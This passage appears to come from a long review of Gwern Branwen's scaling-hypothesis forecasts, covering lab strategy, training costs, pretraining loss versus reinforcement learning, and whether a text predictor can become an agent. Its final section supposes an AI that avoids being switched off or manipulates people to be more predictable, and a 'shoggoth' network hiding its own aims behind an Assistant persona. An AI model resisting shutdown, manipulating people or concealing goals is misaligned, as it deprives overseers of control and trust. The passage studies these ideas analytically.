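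Researchers without such machines had little chance. Peter Norvig, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, recalls building a neural network with fellow graduate students around 1981. They gave up after a night and another day because it still hadn't learned its first real problem. Branwen estimates that a graphics chip from 2020 could do the same amount of computing in 0.8 milliseconds.

Branwen goes too far when he writes that the world's computers and scientific budgets could have produced GPT-3 "decades ago". Training it took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about ten years on a computer running at one petaflop/s, and no supercomputer reached that speed until 2008. GPT-3 could plausibly have been trained several years earlier than it was, but to get to decades he would have to count millions of separate machines that nobody could have combined for a single training run.

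Branwen also describes a second overhang, which would benefit whoever first built a much larger model. Training a model takes far more computation than running it, so the same hardware can then run thousands of copies. The owner can also adapt the model to related tasks, compress it, or use what the engineers learned to train the next one with less computation. OpenAI retrained its Dota 2 program from scratch using the final design, with only 20% of the original training, and the new version won 98% of its games against the old one.

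If hardware and money were no obstacle, progress depended on whether anyone who had them believed in scaling. Branwen asked whether any organisation would treat GPT-3 as a "Sputnik moment", but doubted that many would change their approach, let alone start an arms race. He opened the same discussion by quoting the mathematician Norbert Wiener on the atomic bomb. Wiener argued that the bomb's only real secret was that it could be built, and that once people knew this, scientists anywhere could repeat the work within a few years. Wiener's argument turned out to fit large language models better than Branwen's forecast did.

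### DeepMind changes course

Branwen thought that only a lack of vision kept Google Brain and DeepMind, then separate laboratories with the same parent company, from building a successor to GPT-3. In October 2020 nobody except OpenAI had published a dense model with more than 17 billion parameters.

DeepMind was about to build one. Its researchers collected web pages and code in November 2020, and they date Gopher, their 280-billion-parameter model, to December. They published the results a year later in *Scaling Language Models*. There they say that GPT-3 achieved in practice the gains that scaling laws predicted, and that Gopher's intended uses include research into how language models could contribute to AGI.

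Branwen treated the lack of published models as a sign that the laboratories weren't interested. He should have been more cautious, because he estimates in a footnote that a new research paper is more than six months behind the best unpublished work. In 2021, after Anthropic had raised its first $124 million, he still thought the laboratories weren't interested, though Gopher was by then at least five months old.

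Other companies also built larger models in 2021. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, trained Jurassic-1, with 178 billion parameters, and Microsoft and Nvidia announced Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion. Branwen had written that a critical sign would be whether organisations beyond "the usual suspects" took part. He had listed Microsoft and Nvidia among these, but not AI21. But these increases were far smaller than the 100-fold increase he had in mind. Gopher, for example, was trained on the same amount of text as GPT-3, so it took only about 1.6 times the compute.

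Demis Hassabis has since confirmed much of what Branwen suspected about his doubts. His account appears in UX Magazine's *The Infinity Machine*, an excerpt from Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 book about him, based on conversations after ChatGPT came out. DeepMind had dismissed the idea that "language is intelligence expressed" in its original business plan. Hassabis thought that a system which had only read about the world couldn't understand how heavy a glass is or why it breaks when dropped. He now thinks that language carries more of this knowledge than he had realised, partly because people who have experienced the world give the models feedback. But such feedback can't explain GPT-3's abilities in 2020, because GPT-3 had learned only by predicting text.

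Hassabis also misjudged how much data it would take. He would once have guessed that describing the range of human behaviour takes something like 10^50 bits. He now puts the number of possible human experiences at around 10^13, because the roughly 14 trillion words on the internet seem to capture most of them. The figures are in different units, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters.

These doubts concern what a system can learn from text. Someone could share them and still believe that a simple, enormous network would reach AGI if it learned from games and robots instead, so they differ from the plan Branwen attributed to DeepMind, of inventing the parts of a brain one by one. *Book review*, a LessWrong review of Mallaby's book, gives evidence closer to Branwen's account. It quotes Mallaby's report that Hassabis and his colleagues looked down on OpenAI's work as "all brute force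 and no intelligence". The reviewer adds that DeepMind fell behind for a while because it underestimated scaling laws in about 2019.

### ChatGPT and the merger

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Book review* retells Mallaby's account that AI companies had been fairly cautious about releasing new models until then, and that OpenAI hurried because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch a similar product. Hassabis told Mallaby "This is wartime" five months after ChatGPT's release.

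In April 2023 Google merged Google Brain into DeepMind. In a later note to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen writes that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, ordered the merger and told DeepMind to focus on Gemini, a language model meant to beat ChatGPT. Branwen says this ended the research behind Gato, a single DeepMind network that could chat, play games and control a robot arm.

In 2020 Branwen predicted that DeepMind would never "bet the company" on a risky project. The prediction held for less than three years, until DeepMind gave up other research to build one language model. Its parent company ordered and paid for the gamble, but DeepMind was no longer making the slow, comfortable progress that Branwen had described.

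### What it cost

Branwen had priced models with trillions of parameters at $10 million to $100 million each. At GPT-3's price per unit of compute and with the same amount of text, a dense model with a trillion parameters would have cost about $29 million, and one with 3.5 trillion about $100 million. His arithmetic was right for that way of training, but DeepMind's Chinchilla results showed two years later that it was wasteful. They implied that a trillion-parameter model needs about 400 times GPT-3's compute to be worth training, which would cost $2 billion at the same price. Prices have fallen since. If costs halved every 16 months, as Branwen assumed, a result that cost $2 billion in 2020 would cost about $65 million by the end of 2026.

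He was right that far more money was available. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion for the full year. In July, *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) put the total so far above a trillion dollars. At the third quarter's pace, the four companies spend the inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project about every 12 days.

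Only part of that money goes to training models. It also pays for computers that run models for customers, for ordinary cloud computing and, at Amazon, for warehouses. Still, the total shows how far companies have moved from the budgets of 2020, when Branwen complained that researchers balked at spending a few million dollars.

Branwen also thought OpenAI's bet would succeed through a cycle in which larger models brought new abilities, which attracted money for more compute and still larger models. By 2026 this cycle was clearly running, though spending was ahead of income. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that revenue at Microsoft's cloud business grew 48%, and that its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply. But Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after its investments, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year. Alphabet,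 Google's parent company, lost $500 billion in market value in a day after disappointing results, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled.

### A benchmark and an imagined successor

Branwen also forecast that WinoGrande, the test of ambiguous words, would be solved by the time models reached 10 trillion parameters. Size alone did not help much at first. Gopher scored 70.1% without examples, below the 73% of the best earlier language model and the 83.2% of the best fine-tuned model. In 2023, OpenAI reported 87.5% for GPT-4. Branwen never set a passing score, and OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size.

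Branwen was more specific about GPT-3's successor, which he imagined as an agent that would learn from video and robotics as well as text. Its core would be a network 100 times the size of GPT-3, trained on 100 times the data. He posed this as a question, so when he answered "Roughly, yes" in 2025, he credited himself with something he had not quite predicted.

Branwen's figure for data was close. A hundred times GPT-3's training text is 30 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek trained its largest 2026 model on about 33 trillion. That model is far smaller than a hundred times GPT-3's size, with 1.6 trillion parameters rather than 17.5 trillion, and it uses only a fraction of them on any one token. Branwen was right about training by reward and about models that handle images as well as text. He expected the network to read in both directions and the agent to plan like MuZero, a DeepMind program that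 learns the rules of a game and searches through possible moves. The main language models instead write from left to right and do much of their planning in text.

The table scores the main forecasts, all of which Branwen made in 2020.

| Forecast | What happened | Source for the outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few laboratories will change course, and an arms race is unlikely | Larger dense models in 2021; open competition after November 2022 | *Scaling Language Models*; *Book review* | Wrong |
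| Google's laboratories have the hardware but lack conviction | Hassabis later described his doubts, but DeepMind had Gopher by December 2020 | UX Magazine; *Scaling Language Models* | Right about the leadership's doubts, soon out of date |
| DeepMind will not "bet the company" | Merger and the turn to Gemini in 2023 | *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* | Wrong after 2022 |
| Trillion-parameter models cost $10 million to $100 million | True only with far too little text, as DeepMind showed in 2022 | The Chinchilla paper | Right sum, poor recipe |
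| New abilities will bring in money for more compute | $720 billion to $740 billion of planned investment in 2026 | Fitzgerald; Chittum | Right |
| WinoGrande will fall by 10 trillion parameters | GPT-4 scored 87.5% in 2023 | OpenAI's GPT-4 report | Probably right, but no threshold set |
| A large multimodal network at the core of an agent trained on thousands of tasks | "Roughly, yes", October 2025 | *The Scaling Hypothesis* | Mostly right, though posed as a question |

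### The forecasts of May 2022

Two years after GPT-3, Branwen made new forecasts for the following two years in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*. The page links to a third-party evaluation from October 2024, and Branwen has since added his own verdicts in brackets.

After Chinchilla, Branwen no longer expected dense models with trillions of parameters, and he predicted that PaLM, with 540 billion, would remain the largest dense model. This has held up well among models whose developers publish their size. Growth in size has come from sparse designs like DeepSeek's. In 2020 Branwen had dismissed such models as something like "a few hundred shallow models glued back-to-back", but by 2022 he thought they might become useful. He now says the best ones barely resemble the 2021 versions.

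Branwen expected scaling to succeed next at video, although he warned that the engineering could take a long time. OpenAI demonstrated its video generator Sora in February 2024, within his two-year window. He also expected someone to generate music eventually, and notes that the start-ups Suno and Udio did so and ended up in court. He suggested that automated theorem proving might soon improve suddenly, and language models have since proved new theorems.

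Branwen's forecasts about robustness and continual learning have not come true. He was also following attempts to replace attention with simpler networks. He still considers such a replacement plausible, but concedes that these networks remain "distinctly inferior".

Branwen considers his most important mistake to be his forecast that the technology giants would be "too terrified of PR" to give the public direct access to powerful models. He expected them to use the models behind the scenes, for example to rank search results, and start-ups to produce the striking applications. ChatGPT came out six months later, and the giants rushed to release competitors. He was right about start-ups if OpenAI counts as one.

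Branwen says he doesn't feel bad about this error because nobody, even at OpenAI, foresaw how popular a somewhat improved model with a convenient web page would be. That excuses him for not predicting the date. But his forecast depended on every large company holding back for two years while start-ups demonstrated what the models could do. That caution was already fragile if one false rumour was enough to make OpenAI hurry.

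The same assumption misled him about agents. He predicted that DeepMind would not sell access to a successor to Gato, because a company with good enough agents could sell "employees" instead. By 2026 the leading companies were selling general-purpose agents to anyone who paid. The successor to Gato never appeared, but Branwen had warned that "the wrong person here or there" could stop such a project.

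His forecasts about countries are harder to score. He thought China was probably overrated, but worried that its laboratories had begun to hide their work. DeepSeek's large open models make it harder to defend the view that China was overrated, and they give little support to the worry about secrecy. For Britain, he joked that "UK" is a typo for "USA", and later cited the forced merger of DeepMind, the country's best-known laboratory, as support.

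### Technology and institutions

Branwen forecast technology better than he forecast institutions, though simply counting his correct and incorrect forecasts exaggerates the difference. His forecasts about an arms race, DeepMind's caution and public access all failed because of ChatGPT's success, so they are not independent failures. DeepMind's language model Gopher is separate evidence against him, because work on it began two years before ChatGPT. He also made a large technical error when he predicted that dense models would grow to trillions of parameters, a forecast he later had to reverse.

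Branwen often understood what organisations believed at the time, but he wrongly assumed that they would go on acting on it. He wrote in 2020 that no amount of money could give OpenAI's rivals the conviction they lacked, and that they were too "hidebound" to try to overtake it until it was too late. But Google could copy OpenAI's methods without sharing its beliefs. Once ChatGPT threatened its business, Google had a commercial reason to build a large language model, and Hassabis led the work even though he had long doubted that language was the way to build intelligence.

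## Has scale alone been enough?

AI systems have become far more capable since 2020, as the strong hypothesis predicts. But besides enlarging their networks, developers chose better training text, rewarded models for correct answers, and let them reason for longer before replying. The progress supports the hypothesis only to the extent that scale produced it.

### Late 2026

Models have improved fastest at mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) recalls that in 2023 people complained that a model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. By 2025 a model could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In the autumn of 2026 an OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had carried a million-dollar prize since 2000.

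Models have also improved at less tidy work. The leading ones often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

There is still plenty of work that AI systems can't do. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says they are worse than people at almost everything. He says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do his video editor's job, and he still calls it a narrow intelligence. Toby Ord makes a similar distinction within mathematics, where he sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either.

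All this easily meets Branwen's definition, which requires only increasingly sophisticated behaviour. It falls short of AGI if AGI means matching people across most intellectual work.

### The same loss, better answers

Researchers can use pretraining loss to separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training. Jared Kaplan, who co-wrote the 2020 scaling laws paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. If two models have the same loss but one is much more capable, better text prediction can't explain the difference.

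In the reinforcement learning stage, a model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics exercises and coding tasks. Training then makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. OpenAI's o1 and o3 learned this way to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, so they also use more inference compute, the computation used to produce a reply.

OpenAI published the pretraining losses of 13 of its models in November 2026, including GPT-4.5, whose loss outsiders had not known until then. It measured them on its own code, so they aren't comparable with other companies' figures. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, lists four of these models with their scores on a capability index:

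| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o3 had almost the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model at its release, had a clearly lower loss than GPT-4o but scored only 10 points higher. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

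The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had not trained it to reason at length. With that training, it might have beaten o3. The table also doesn't show how much o3 gained from reinforcement learning and how much from spending longer on each answer.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and training after pretraining. However, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens when it built GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, which could hide some improvement in pretraining.

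Open models allow a more systematic estimate, because anyone can measure their losses. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov (2026) studied 19 open reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. The paper fits a formula that uses a model's pretraining loss and release date to predict its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that improvement (between 35% and 75%) didn't require a lower loss.

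The other half isn't entirely due to scale, because better data and better designs also lower the loss. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models, whose developers may divide their effort differently.

### Pretraining speeds up again

Pretraining became more important again in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

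This may have mattered a good deal for mathematics. OpenAI puts GPT-4's loss at about 0.91 and says a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). OpenAI had been training models to reason since o1, but that training did not produce such results when applied to the pretrained models of 2024. However, reinforcement learning also improved in the meantime, and no one outside OpenAI can say how much that and the lower loss each contributed.

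A faster fall in loss doesn't necessarily come from larger training runs. OpenAI's graph plots its points by date, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see them plotted against training compute. On LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. It could then quickly use computing power it already had. If so, the steep line in 2026 partly reflects progress delayed from 2024 and 2025.

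Ord suspected that the graph's shape was an artefact, because OpenAI measured loss on code and newer models train on more code. Ivanov got similar results whether he measured loss on code, web pages or other text. That makes an artefact less likely for open models, but OpenAI's mix of training data may have changed more than theirs.

Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, who co-wrote the 2020 scaling laws paper, said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations each to train, and many took far fewer. The Chinese outlet 机器之心 reported this in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) and added that the statement covers models that advanced the state of the art.

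A training run of 10^26 operations uses about 320 times GPT-3's compute, but only five times Ord's estimate for GPT-4. By DeepMind's formula, a fivefold increase barely lowers the loss, so larger training runs can't explain most of the difference between GPT-4 and these Claude models.

The figure understates how much computing power Anthropic needed, because each final run depends on many earlier experiments. But researchers use experiments to find better methods, so this use of compute is closer to the plan Branwen attributed to DeepMind than to his own.

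### Better text and better designs

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure how much improved methods had contributed to pretraining progress. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model, and a public collection of training text. They trained models on combinations of recipes and collections, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They couldn't compare losses, because a model has an advantage on text that resembles its training data.

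At 10^19 operations, the 2025 text gave the same performance as the 2019 text with a twelfth of the compute. The newer recipes cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7. These improvements were mostly independent, so together they would reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 44, or a little under twofold per year.

That is well below the threefold yearly saving that Epoch AI estimated. Patel and Han's largest models used 30,000 times less compute than GPT-3, which may account for some of the gap. Small models have little capacity to spare for bad text, so careful filtering probably helps them more than large ones. Some improvements to the recipe matter only in large runs. Patel and Han think the main value of this work was making it possible to use more compute, by preventing training from breaking down or running out of memory.

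This makes it hard to divide the credit between scale and invention. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the problem with invented numbers. In this example, splitting a network into specialised parts saves 10% of the compute in a small run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A researcher who adds the new design before scaling up will credit it with almost nothing, while one who scales up first will credit it with a fourfold gain, even though both end up with the same model.

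Raschka describes a similar dependence between the stages of development. He says pretraining supplies knowledge, later training gives the model access to it, and the harness (the software that connects a model to tools and manages its work) lets the model apply it. A good harness can't make up for missing knowledge, and even a knowledgeable model needs a harness to run its own code. The percentage of improvement credited to each stage would therefore depend on the order in which the stages were added.

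### Does reinforcement learning scale?

Ord's main argument about recent progress is that reinforcement learning has produced large gains for the compute it used, but that this can't last. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, he estimates that a model can learn 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information from an hour of reinforcement learning than from an hour of pretraining.

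Pretraining corrects the model at every token. In reinforcement learning, the model may write thousands of tokens and then learn only whether its final answer was right. That is at most one bit of information, and much less if the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. The training can still be worthwhile, because that one bit can indicate whether a proof works, while much of what a model learns from ordinary text has little to do with reasoning.

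Ord's other evidence comes from OpenAI's own charts. *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, also by Ord, compares two ways of raising a model's score on AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students:

- When OpenAI let o1 use 100 times as much inference compute, its score rose from about 20% to 80%.
- When OpenAI used 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning, the score rose from about 33% to 66%.

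On the slope for reinforcement learning, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much training. In a later chart for o3, a 10,000-fold increase raised the score from about 26% to 88%, which fits this estimate. Ord also makes a rough comparison with pretraining, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more compute. He estimates that a similar improvement would require 1,000 times more inference compute, or a million times more reinforcement learning.

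Developers could afford such increases because they had been spending almost nothing on reinforcement learning. Ord suggests that the first round added only about 1% to the cost of training a model. Most of the benefit came from enabling the model to make good use of much longer reasoning, about 30 times as long in one example. The developer pays for that extra reasoning every time someone uses the model.

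In July 2025, xAI suggested that reinforcement learning for Grok 4 took as much compute as pretraining. At that point, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute multiplies the total cost of training by 5.5. Ord expected that after one more such increase, reinforcement learning would no longer bring gains at little extra cost, and that further progress from it would come mostly from longer and more expensive reasoning.

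Ord's slopes are based on limited data, mainly from one company and one contest. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of the original o1 charts, so he had to work out the scale from the spacing of the marks. Percentages are also an awkward measure, because a score can't rise above 100% however much a model improves. The slopes also describe the methods of 2024 and 2025. Companies have good reason to look for training methods that let models learn more from each attempt, and a better method could have a different slope.

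The recurring cost of long reasoning also matters less for mathematical proofs, which have to be found only once. Solving a Millennium Prize problem is worth almost any price for 88 hours of computation. Ord's objection is much stronger for everyday work, where a company may pay for the same kind of reasoning millions of times.

Newer data support parts of Ord's argument. Ivanov's result shows that open models kept improving at a fixed loss up to July 2026, but a straight line through 18 months of data can't show whether the gains were slowing by the end. Ord also wrote that pretraining had stalled, which OpenAI's loss figures support up to 2025 but not after. Because pretraining began improving again, his outlook was too pessimistic. For the same reason, the successes of 2026 don't show that reinforcement learning could have sustained progress alone.

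### Two ways to read the record

A supporter of the strong hypothesis can say that all these methods are simple and general, and that most of them improve with more computing power. Reinforcement learning applies one procedure to any task with a checkable answer, and longer reasoning runs the same network more times. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that these methods mostly "harness" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

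Patel adds that these methods spread well beyond the tasks they were invented for. Researchers designed the Transformer for translation, but it also turned out to be good at predicting all kinds of text and generating images. Reasoning models were developed on school mathematics and simple programming problems, and became useful in many other fields.

Planning may be the best evidence for this view. Language models do much of their planning in the text they generate, without the built-in search that Branwen had expected. Under DeepMind's approach, as Branwen described it, researchers would have had to find the right planning algorithm and then scale it up.

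A critic can reply that someone still had to invent reinforcement learning for language models, and that larger pretraining runs would not have supplied it. GPT-4.5 is the closest thing to an experiment on this point. It was OpenAI's largest model yet, but a model with a higher loss beat it because OpenAI had trained that model to reason. People also had to invent ways to filter the text and keep large runs stable. This history resembles Branwen's weak hypothesis in that people kept searching for methods and then scaled up the ones that worked.

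Companies in 2026 put one large network through several kinds of training and connect it to tools. This is far simpler than the brain-like system of separate modules that Branwen thought DeepMind wanted, but it involves more than scaling up GPT-3.

The two sides are partly defending different sentences:

- *Predicting more text with ever larger networks is enough.* This is the narrowest version, and the one that GPT-4.5 damages most.
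- *One scalable network is enough if it learns by prediction and by reward on varied tasks, and has plenty of time to reason.* The first reading needs something like this. It is also close to the bet that Branwen attributed to OpenAI in 2020.
- *Progress needed general methods that larger pretraining runs would not have produced.* The second reading needs this, and the evidence for it is good.
- *AGI needs many separate algorithms, each of which people must find.* This is Branwen's weak hypothesis, and little that has happened since 2020 supports it.

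The second and third of these sentences are compatible, so the dispute is about whether a few general inventions count against "scale". Branwen's definition doesn't settle that, because it allows for discovering a scalable architecture but doesn't mention discovering a training method.

Even the narrowest version could still be true, because companies' use of reinforcement learning doesn't show that pretraining alone would never be enough. A pretraining run with a million times GPT-3's compute might produce a model that reasons well without being trained on any reward. Nobody has paid for that experiment, and nobody has much reason to while reinforcement learning gets better results for less money. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's complaint that supporters can always wait for the next model therefore applies to this version.

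The remaining weaknesses could provide a better test. If the same training, with more video and more varied tasks, produced a model that could learn a video editor's job, that would support the broader version of the strong hypothesis. If models could do this only after people designed a new kind of memory or perception system, the weak hypothesis would seem much more plausible than it does now.

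Larger pretraining runs may matter less from here on, whichever reading is right. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it plausible that further training alone could turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. If so, models would have needed scale to reach a certain level, but other methods could improve them from there.

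### What researchers expect

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a large society of researchers, published a panel report on the future of the field. Its survey had 475 respondents, most of them academics, and 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current AI approaches would yield AGI.

That result often doesn't closely match the hypothesis people use it against. Respondents may or may not have counted reasoning models, which were only a few months old, as "current approaches". Someone could also think a new architecture is needed and still believe it would succeed mainly through scale. The respondents answered before AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, so some may have changed their minds.

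Sara Hooker, the former head of the research laboratory Cohere Labs, has made the most direct case against relying on scale. She asked whether bigger is always better in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). In her later essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, she argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing quickly.

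Dubach (2026), in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, summarises Hooker's evidence that smaller models can outperform much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM, with 176 billion. Hooker found the same trend in two years of submissions to a public leaderboard for open models. She also argues that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss, not how well a model will do in use.

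Part of this evidence shows only that parameter count is a bad measure of scale. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, so even the 8-billion-parameter version took about 7 × 10^23 operations, more than twice as many as GPT-3. The comparison with Falcon is better evidence for Hooker, because training Falcon on 3.5 trillion tokens took about five times as much compute as training the smaller model that beat it.

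Comparisons between old and new models also can't show that scale has stopped working, because the methods that improve small models can usually improve large ones too. But Hooker's doubts about predicting performance from compute have held up well. The Claude models that McCandlish described and the scores of GPT-4o and o3 show large gains that training compute or loss alone would not have predicted.

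Patel changed his mind in the other direction. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel argues that AI systems will find whatever methods are still missing, not that scaling today's models will be enough. He thinks AI research resembles the parts of mathematics at which models already excel, because it rewards persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields. Researchers can also check many of the results, for example by measuring a new model's loss on unseen text. Cindy Wu, a reader, objected that most of the work is turning vague goals into measurements that a model can't cheat. Patel answered that good measurements already exist, and that improvements in learning methods tend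 to show up on many of them at once.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagree mainly about whether AI systems could improve themselves enormously with a fixed amount of computing power and real-world data. Erdil puts the chance of this happening within three years at 10% to 20%, because he doesn't think the evidence justifies high confidence that the improvements would keep compounding. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

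Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Patel's stricter test of general ability is how quickly a system can master a game it has never seen.

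## What did the essay say about agency and risk, and does it hold?

The original essay says little about how a scaled-up network might be dangerous. Branwen returned to the subject in an appendix, "It From Byte", which he wrote in 2022 or later. He argues there that a model which only predicts text can become an agent, meaning something that plans and acts towards a goal, and that developers can't reliably prevent this by filtering its training data.

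In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen writes that "a sufficiently accurate simulation of an agent just is an agent." Most writing records people who want something. To predict what a general will order, or what the villain of a thriller will do next, a model has to infer that person's goal and how they would pursue it. Researchers already accept that a program can learn to act by imitating records of an agent's behaviour, and Branwen sees no reason to treat text differently.

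Branwen's main example is SayCan, Google's robotics system. Someone asks for a can of Coke, a language model plans the steps, and the robot often fetches it. He says that anyone who won't call this an agent still needs another word to describe its dangers. He also doubts that a model is safe just because it has no body. Within weeks of getting access to GPT-3 in July 2020, people were using it to control web browsers.

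### Would other data be safer?

Branwen thinks agency could appear even in a network trained only on measurements of nature, with no human writing and no pictures or videos of people. Treating a thing as if it had a goal, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, is often the most efficient way to predict it.

You could predict a river's course by simulating every current, or by looking at a map and asking which way the water would go if its goal were to get as low as possible. Physicists can similarly calculate the path of light through water by finding the route that takes the least time. A network that had to predict thousands of such systems might learn one general procedure, which would identify the system and the quantity to minimise, then find the path that minimises it. An agent chooses a plan in much the same way.

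Branwen doesn't expect this to happen in a network that models only Pluto's orbit, since it could simply learn the answer. He can't say whether adding a few thousand other solar systems would be enough, and calls the question "an empirical matter".

Branwen then considers training a network on the most general data he can think of, the output of random Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. A random one has no goal, so a network trained on a single machine would only learn that machine's rules. But if every example came from a different machine, the network would have to infer the rules from what was already on the tape. Branwen compares this to knowing what your odd neighbour will do next without knowing why. He says inferring such rules may be the simplest possible theory of mind, in which case no data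 would be safe.

This part of the appendix is speculative, and the river is a weaker example than it looks. Water follows the local slope and will sit in a lake even if there is a lower valley over the next ridge, so someone who took the river's "goal" literally would sometimes predict the wrong path. More importantly, a network can use goals to make predictions without having any itself, just as a physicist can calculate the path of light without wanting the light to arrive. At most, the argument suggests that a network might learn a planning procedure that later training could build on.

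Branwen reports no experiment on this, and he warns that a model which shows no agency may still have it, so the claim is hard to refute by watching how a model behaves. A better test would train one network on a single orbit and another on thousands of different systems, and see which learns a planning task faster. The experimenter would still have to rule out that varied data helps with every task, not just planning.

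### A role-player or a kind of physics?

Branwen had said that anyone who uses GPT for long enough starts to see it as an agent that only cares about playing roles. In a reply quoted in the appendix, Janus compares this to treating physics as an agent whose sole concern is to move the universe forward correctly. The laws of physics have no goals, even though they govern animals that do. Likewise, a network can write a prisoner who wants to escape and a guard who wants to stop him without favouring either.

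Janus had given some evidence for this view in a comment on nostalgebraist's 2021 draft. GPT-3 sorted five-number lists correctly 28% of the time when the prompt described the task in plain English, 50% with ten worked examples, and 76% when the prompt looked like Python documentation and included no examples. A single role-player trying to do its best should have used its best method every time. Janus saw no "puppetmaster" behind the characters, but expected this to change as models grew. In reply, nostalgebraist suspected that GPT-3 had no sorting procedure and was drawing on compressed memories of programming tutorials.

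Both sides accept that the characters can plan and act, but they differ over what to expect from the model as a whole. An agent that cared about accurate prediction might try to make people more predictable, or to avoid being switched off. Pretraining gives little reason to expect such behavior, because it compares each prediction with a text that already exists, so the model's output never affects what it has to predict next.

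Janus called the agent in Branwen's account of GPT an "epicycle", after the extra circles that astronomers added to keep the Earth at the centre. Branwen answered that his view is more like putting the Sun at the centre, which feels wrong but is simpler and more useful. He points out that physicists can calculate a system's behaviour step by step or treat the whole system as minimising something, and get the same answer. The two methods do agree for a planet, but the two descriptions of GPT lead to different forecasts about shutdown and manipulation, so they can't be two ways of writing the same theory.

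The dispute has taken a new form in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026). The paper proposes that a network learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant that users talk to. It contrasts two views of the underlying network. In one, the network is a "shoggoth", a monster from horror fiction, that has its own aims and uses the Assistant as a mask. In the other, the network has no aims and runs the Assistant the way an operating system runs a program.

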